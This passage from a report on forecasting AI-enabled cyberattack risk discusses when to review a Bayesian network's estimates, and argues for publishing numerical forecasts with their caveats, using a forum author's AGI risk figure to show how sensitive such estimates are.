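| An observed rate falls outside the network's 90% range | The table for that node | Ask different experts and check their sources |
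| Six months pass without any other trigger | Anything nobody has noticed | Recheck the entries that most affect the forecast |

The six-month limit is a judgment call, but Cybench scores more than quadrupled in about a year and a half, so an annual review could easily come too late. Someone outside the team that built the network should decide whether a trigger has occurred, because the builders have an interest in keeping their forecasts in use. Until the new tests are finished, the old forecast should carry a warning.

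### Whether to publish the numbers

SaferAI publishes figures but advises against using them for decisions. Murray and colleagues argue that explicit numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree and then improve the estimates. A forecast that attacks will double is also much easier to prove wrong than a forecast that they will become "significantly" more common.

Their own study supports this argument. The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI's tasks became harder. This difference may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, but a verbal assessment would probably not have shown the pattern. Using numbers also made a possible mistake visible, since one expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline figure without it. The forum network's author published a 50% chance that someone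 builds a dangerous AGI nobody wants, so critics can find and dispute that figure.

Numerical estimates can look more reliable than they are. The forum network's risk estimate is 1.68%, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points, but that standard deviation covers only the ranges the author chose for the inputs, with the diagram fixed. Raising the probability of vulnerable systems from 20% to 50%, which is about the top of the author's range, increases the risk to 3.9%. If a working design and affordability also always occur together, the risk reaches 6.1%, more than three standard deviations above the published figure.

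This is a good reason to change the headline but not to withhold the tables. The author could have reported a risk "between under 1% and about 6%, depending mainly on how vulnerable our systems are", and put the decimals in an appendix for people who want to check the calculation. Without published numbers, officials would still have to decide how much to spend on prevention, and would rely on private estimates that nobody else could examine. People could still quote a figure without its caveats, so the date, the main assumption and the range should appear in the same sentence as the forecast.
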